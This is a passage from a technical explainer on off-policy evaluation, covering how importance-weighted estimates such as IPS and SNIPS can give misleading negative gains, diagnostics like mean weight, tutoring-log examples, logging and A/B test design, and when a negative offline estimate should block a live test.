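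With 100,000 records, a negative estimate is strong evidence that the learned policy is worse, but only if the weights are right. If a rule forbids B in 30% of contexts, the estimated value of always playing B converges to 0.105 when B's reward rate is 0.15 and to 0.07 when it is 0.10. Both values are below the logged average of about 0.12, so almost every long log gives a negative estimate in either case, and the sign does not show which policy is better.

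### Opposite signs in tutoring logs

*Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the sign of the estimate depends on the estimator. It studies tutoring systems that choose the difficulty of a student's next exercise. A failed exercise earns a reward of zero, and a solved one earns more the harder it is.

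One of the evaluated policies is based on the Rasch model, a standard model of test answers in which the chance of success depends only on the student's proficiency minus the exercise's difficulty. The policy chooses difficulties close to the one with the highest expected reward under that model. The table gives its gain over the tutoring system's own policy, with the values of both policies estimated by the same method on students held out from training.

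| | Assistments2015 | Assistments2009 | RoboMission |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | −9% | −33% | −14% |
| SNIPS | +23% | −16% | +20% |
| Doubly robust | +27% | −3% | +20% |
| Reward model alone | +33% | +21% | +21% |
| Implied mean weight | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Calibration gap of the Rasch model | 0.032 | 0.111 | 0.021 |

The paper does not report the mean weights, but dividing the IPS estimate by the SNIPS estimate gives them. For Assistments2015, the mean weight is 0.804 / 1.083 = 0.74. The system's own policy has a mean weight of almost exactly 1 on the same data.

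On Assistments2015, IPS therefore does not count about a quarter of the learned policy's decisions, which with these rewards is the same as scoring them zero. Assuming missing coverage is the only fault in the estimate, the learned policy is worse than the old one only if the uncounted decisions earn less than about 0.30 on average, compared with 1.08 for the counted ones. Nothing else in the results suggests that they are that bad.

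In the same calculation for Assistments2009, by contrast, the counted decisions earn 0.54 on average, and the uncounted ones would have to earn more than twice as much for the policy to match the old one. SNIPS and the doubly robust estimate are also negative. Only the reward model predicts a gain, and its calibration gap (how far its predicted success rates are from the observed ones) is larger here than on the study's other three datasets. Girard and colleagues conclude that the model seems to predict gains from harder exercises that the logged data do not support.

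The negative estimate on Assistments2015 is therefore probably a weighting error, while the one on Assistments2009 is a real warning. Neither proves harm. The tables contain no confidence intervals, and the held-out fifth of Assistments2009 has only about 800 students, so a doubly robust estimate of −3% could easily be noise.

The propensities are also fitted rather than recorded, and they seem to be wrong in both directions. A policy trained to maximise IPS on Assistments2015 has a mean weight of about 1.18 on the held-out students, and its gain is 44% by IPS but 22% by SNIPS. The low mean weights may also arise because the Rasch policy spreads its choices over a continuous range, which may extend past the hardest exercise available.

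SNIPS can still be wrong when the mean weight is low. On a fourth dataset, from the French digital-skills platform Pix, Girard and colleagues compared estimates for the system's final policy with a reference value of 1.981. IPS gave 1.781, about 10% too low, and SNIPS gave 2.171, about 10% too high. The system had assigned easier exercises in early rounds, and SNIPS gave most of the weight to later rounds, which had higher rewards. Rewards for the uncounted decisions on Pix were roughly half those for the counted ones. If the same were true on Assistments2015, the gain would be about 7%, still positive but far below 23%.

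### Finding the cause of a negative figure

*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) uses three diagnostics for an importance-weighted estimate, namely the effective sample size, the width of the confidence interval and the distance of the mean weight from 1. In its example all three agree, and the paper discards estimates that fail them. When they disagree, the order of the checks matters. A confidence interval measures only noise, so an analyst who starts there may get a narrow interval around a badly biased figure. A sensible order is:

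1. Compute the mean weight before any clipping, then recompute the gain with SNIPS and with a shifted reward. If the sign changes, it came from how the estimator counted records, and the negative figure is not evidence about the policy. The next step is then to look for wrong propensities and missing actions.
2. Work out how many of the learned policy's decisions the log covers poorly, and what those decisions would have to earn for the true gain to be zero. If that reward is plausible, the question is still open.
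3. Compute an interval that allows for noise. If it includes zero, estimate how many more records would settle the matter.
4. If the interval lies wholly below zero, look for causes outside the estimator, such as hidden factors in the old decisions, a change in the mix of users, or a reward that measures the wrong outcome.

Bottou and colleagues separate the second and third steps with two intervals. The inner interval covers what the poorly explored decisions could have earned, and the outer interval covers noise from the limited number of records. Collecting more records of the same kind would narrow a wide outer interval but not a wide inner one. Narrowing the inner interval requires a change in how the system collects data.

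In the original two-action system, support holds everywhere, so with a weight limit above 100 the inner interval has no width and all the uncertainty comes from noise. When a rule forbids B in 30% of contexts, the inner interval for the policy's value is 0.30 wide, and a longer log doesn't narrow it.

Jeunen and London proved that the mean weight can fail to reveal a hidden cause, so the fourth step depends mostly on knowing how people or systems made the old decisions. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to the sickest patients and the records omit how sick they were, a policy that uses the treatment more often can look harmful even when it is better.

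Reuse bias tends to raise a policy's estimate on its training records, so a clearly negative estimate on those records is a stronger warning than the same estimate on fresh records.

An analyst should run these checks on positive estimates too. A team that investigates only the negative ones will explain away some real losses and accept false gains.

### Keeping, restricting, exploring or testing

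Until the cause is clear, practitioners usually keep the old policy. When coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting intervals and delaying deployment until more data arrive. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that their safe rule, which also falls back on the old policy, becomes less cautious as the log grows and eventually selects the best candidate. That guarantee does not help if the log lacks actions the candidate would take, and keeping the old policy without collecting data on those actions can postpone the answer indefinitely.

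A team can also restrict the new policy to actions that the log covers well, as Sawarni and colleagues do when they return uncertain cases to the old policy. Similarly, a policy trained to maximise SNIPS on the Assistments2009 tutoring data stayed close to the system's existing choices. Its gain was about 7% by both IPS and SNIPS and 8% by the doubly robust estimate, with a mean weight of 1.01, whereas the Rasch policy had a negative gain on the same data by three estimators. The estimates for the SNIPS-trained policy also lack intervals, but they agree with each other.

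#### Logging more exploration

If the problem is coverage, the team can add randomness to the logging policy. At Bing, Bottou and colleagues randomly scaled the thresholds that decide which advertisements get a prominent position, usually by a factor between 0.52 and 1.74, and collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used this log to estimate the effect of lowering the thresholds by 18%, and the estimates closely matched the results from a second group of pages that used the lower thresholds. Compared with a group without randomisation, the random scaling slightly raised the number of prominent advertisements per page but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

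Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive the best probabilities for such a log. For rewards of 0 or 1, the IPS estimate of a known policy π has the lowest variance if the system logs each action with probability proportional to

π(a | x) · √r*(x, a),

where r* is again the average reward. The first factor favours actions that the new policy would take, and the second favours actions that often earn a reward, because those contribute most to the variance of IPS. Suppose two actions earn a reward 90% and 10% of the time, and the new policy takes the worse one 90% of the time. The best logging policy takes that action only 75% of the time. This log estimates the new policy's value more precisely than running the policy itself would, and it earns more reward in the meantime.

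The formula requires reward rates that nobody knows exactly. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling noisy predictions of these rates toward their average for each context before using them. To compare several candidate policies later, the team can replace π with the square root of the average of π² over the candidates.

Even a rough design can help a great deal. In one simulation, the system had 10,000 possible items and the new policy chose evenly among the ten best. Logging 1,000 records by choosing evenly among the ten items with the highest predicted rewards gave the same accuracy as logging 100,000 records with items drawn uniformly at random.

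Such a narrow log is risky for checking the sign of a gain. Douglas and colleagues show that leaving out rarely used actions can reduce the total error when records are few, because it reduces noise by more than it adds bias. With positive rewards, however, that bias always lowers the estimate and can itself produce a false negative. A team that wants to know whether a new policy is better should use a logging policy that gives at least a small probability to every action the new policy might take.

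#### A small randomised test

A live test can settle the question faster. Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, point out that an ordinary test wastes traffic when the two policies often choose the same action. Their design draws each action directly, with probability proportional to

|π_new(a | x) − π_old(a | x)| · √s(x, a),

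where s is the average squared difference between the reward and a model's prediction. The test therefore concentrates on actions about which the policies disagree and whose rewards are hard to predict. The analyst fits the model on old logs and fixes the design before the test starts, so a poor model adds noise but no bias.

The two-action example shows how much this can reduce the number of records needed. Suppose the new policy raises B's share from 1% to 2%, and B is the better action, with a reward rate of 0.15. An ordinary test compares the average rewards of two equal groups, and nearly everyone in both groups gets A. Under the normal approximation, this test needs about 12.7 million records for an even chance of a positive 95% lower bound. Reweighting the same data with known probabilities and a good reward model reduces this to about 26,000. Drawing A and B almost equally often reduces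 it to about 1,400.

When the new policy always plays B, the design again needs about 1,400 records, compared with 45,000 from the original log. But an ordinary test would be almost as good, because its two groups already differ in nearly every decision.

Gupta and Maji's simulations show smaller savings than the first case. With many actions and partly overlapping policies, their best design needed 39% to 51% of the traffic to match the accuracy of a balanced test. With 10,000 records, it detected a real difference 1.5 to 2.1 times as often as the balanced test. These results come from simulated users, and the method requires control over the probability of each action, which some live systems do not allow.

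A small test can also choose the wrong policy. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi and Ushiku, 2026) found that ordinary live tests can make this mistake more often than offline evaluation. Errors partly cancel when both policies are compared on the same records, but not in a live test, because the two groups' errors are independent. A team that runs a short test because the offline figure was negative should therefore compute an interval for the test result as well.

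### Whether a negative estimate should be a veto

When offline screening decides which policies reach a live test, a negative estimate can keep a policy from being tested live. According to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, policies are screened offline because live experiments may need millions of users to detect small effects and can give those users worse service in the meantime.

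The main argument for a veto is that deploying a harmful policy hurts users or patients, whereas rejecting a good one leaves things as they were. Wang also assumes that a wrong replacement is harmful. A fixed rule also stops a team from re-analysing a disappointing log until some estimator gives a positive number. With five estimators and several ways to clip the weights, a team that wants to launch a policy will often find a positive estimate.

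The argument against a veto is that it rejects policies for differing greatly from the logging policy, whether they are good or bad. The table shows how often a veto based on a log of 1,000 records would reject the policy that always plays B.

| How often the logging policy plays B | Rejected if B's reward rate is 0.15 (better) | Rejected if B's reward rate is 0.10 (worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 9% | 82% |
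| 1 in 10 | 23% | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 90% |

With good overlap, the veto removes most bad policies and keeps most good ones. When the logging policy plays B once in a thousand times, the veto rejects nearly every policy. The actions of a rejected policy then stay rare in the log, so the next policy that relies on them is likely to be rejected for the same reason.

If deploying a worse policy does more harm than missing a better one, that is a good reason not to deploy a policy on weak evidence, but a weaker reason not to test it. In the small test above, B gets about 730 of the 1,400 decisions. If B's reward rate is 0.10 and A's is 0.12, the test loses about 15 clicks. If B's rate is instead 0.15, a site with 100,000 decisions a day loses about 3,000 clicks every day it keeps the old policy. The researchers at Criteo and Adyen also treated a missed improvement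 as worse than a useless live test. In medicine the balance can be different, since even a short test may cause irreversible harm.

Limited capacity for live tests is a better reason to be selective, but a negative estimate that is only weak evidence is a poor basis for choosing candidates. Suppose only one candidate in 20 is an improvement and the rest are like the worse policy in the example. A negative estimate from 1,000 records, with B logged 1% of the time, lowers a candidate's chance of being better from 5% to about 4%. If 4% is too low to justify a live test, 5% probably is too, and the decision depends more on the poor record of earlier candidates than on the log.

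A more defensible rule is to reject a policy without a test only when the upper confidence bound on its gain is below the smallest improvement worth having. This rule still removes candidates that the log covers well and that clearly offer too little. It does not reject a policy merely because the log contains too few of its actions. Such a policy can still be restricted, evaluated on a better log or tried in a small test.
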